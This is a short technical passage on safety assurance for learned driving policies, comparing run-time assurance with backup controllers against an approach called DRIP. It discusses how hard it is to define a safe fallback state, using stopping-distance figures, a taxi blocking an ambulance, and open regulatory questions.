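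If the claim is only that the car stays in its lane, run-time assurance is easier to defend than DRIP because it needs no derivatives from the human driver and no contraction under the learned policy. But it provides no evidence of how well the policy drives inside the safe region, and a poor policy would trigger the backup constantly. A bound on the imitation gap would help show that interventions will be rare.

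The hardest part for a road vehicle is finding a backup that is safe everywhere. For valet parking, stopping is usually enough. A car braking at 5 m/s² from 30 km/h stops in about 7 m. From 108 km/h, the same braking takes 90 m and six seconds, and leaves the car standing in a highway lane. In a city, a stopped taxi may block an ambulance, one of the failures NHTSA complained about. Regulators are still discussing what a car should do after such a stop. A British paper from September 2026 lists open questions about how to define the safe state, how to assess its risk and what obligations follow once the car reaches it.
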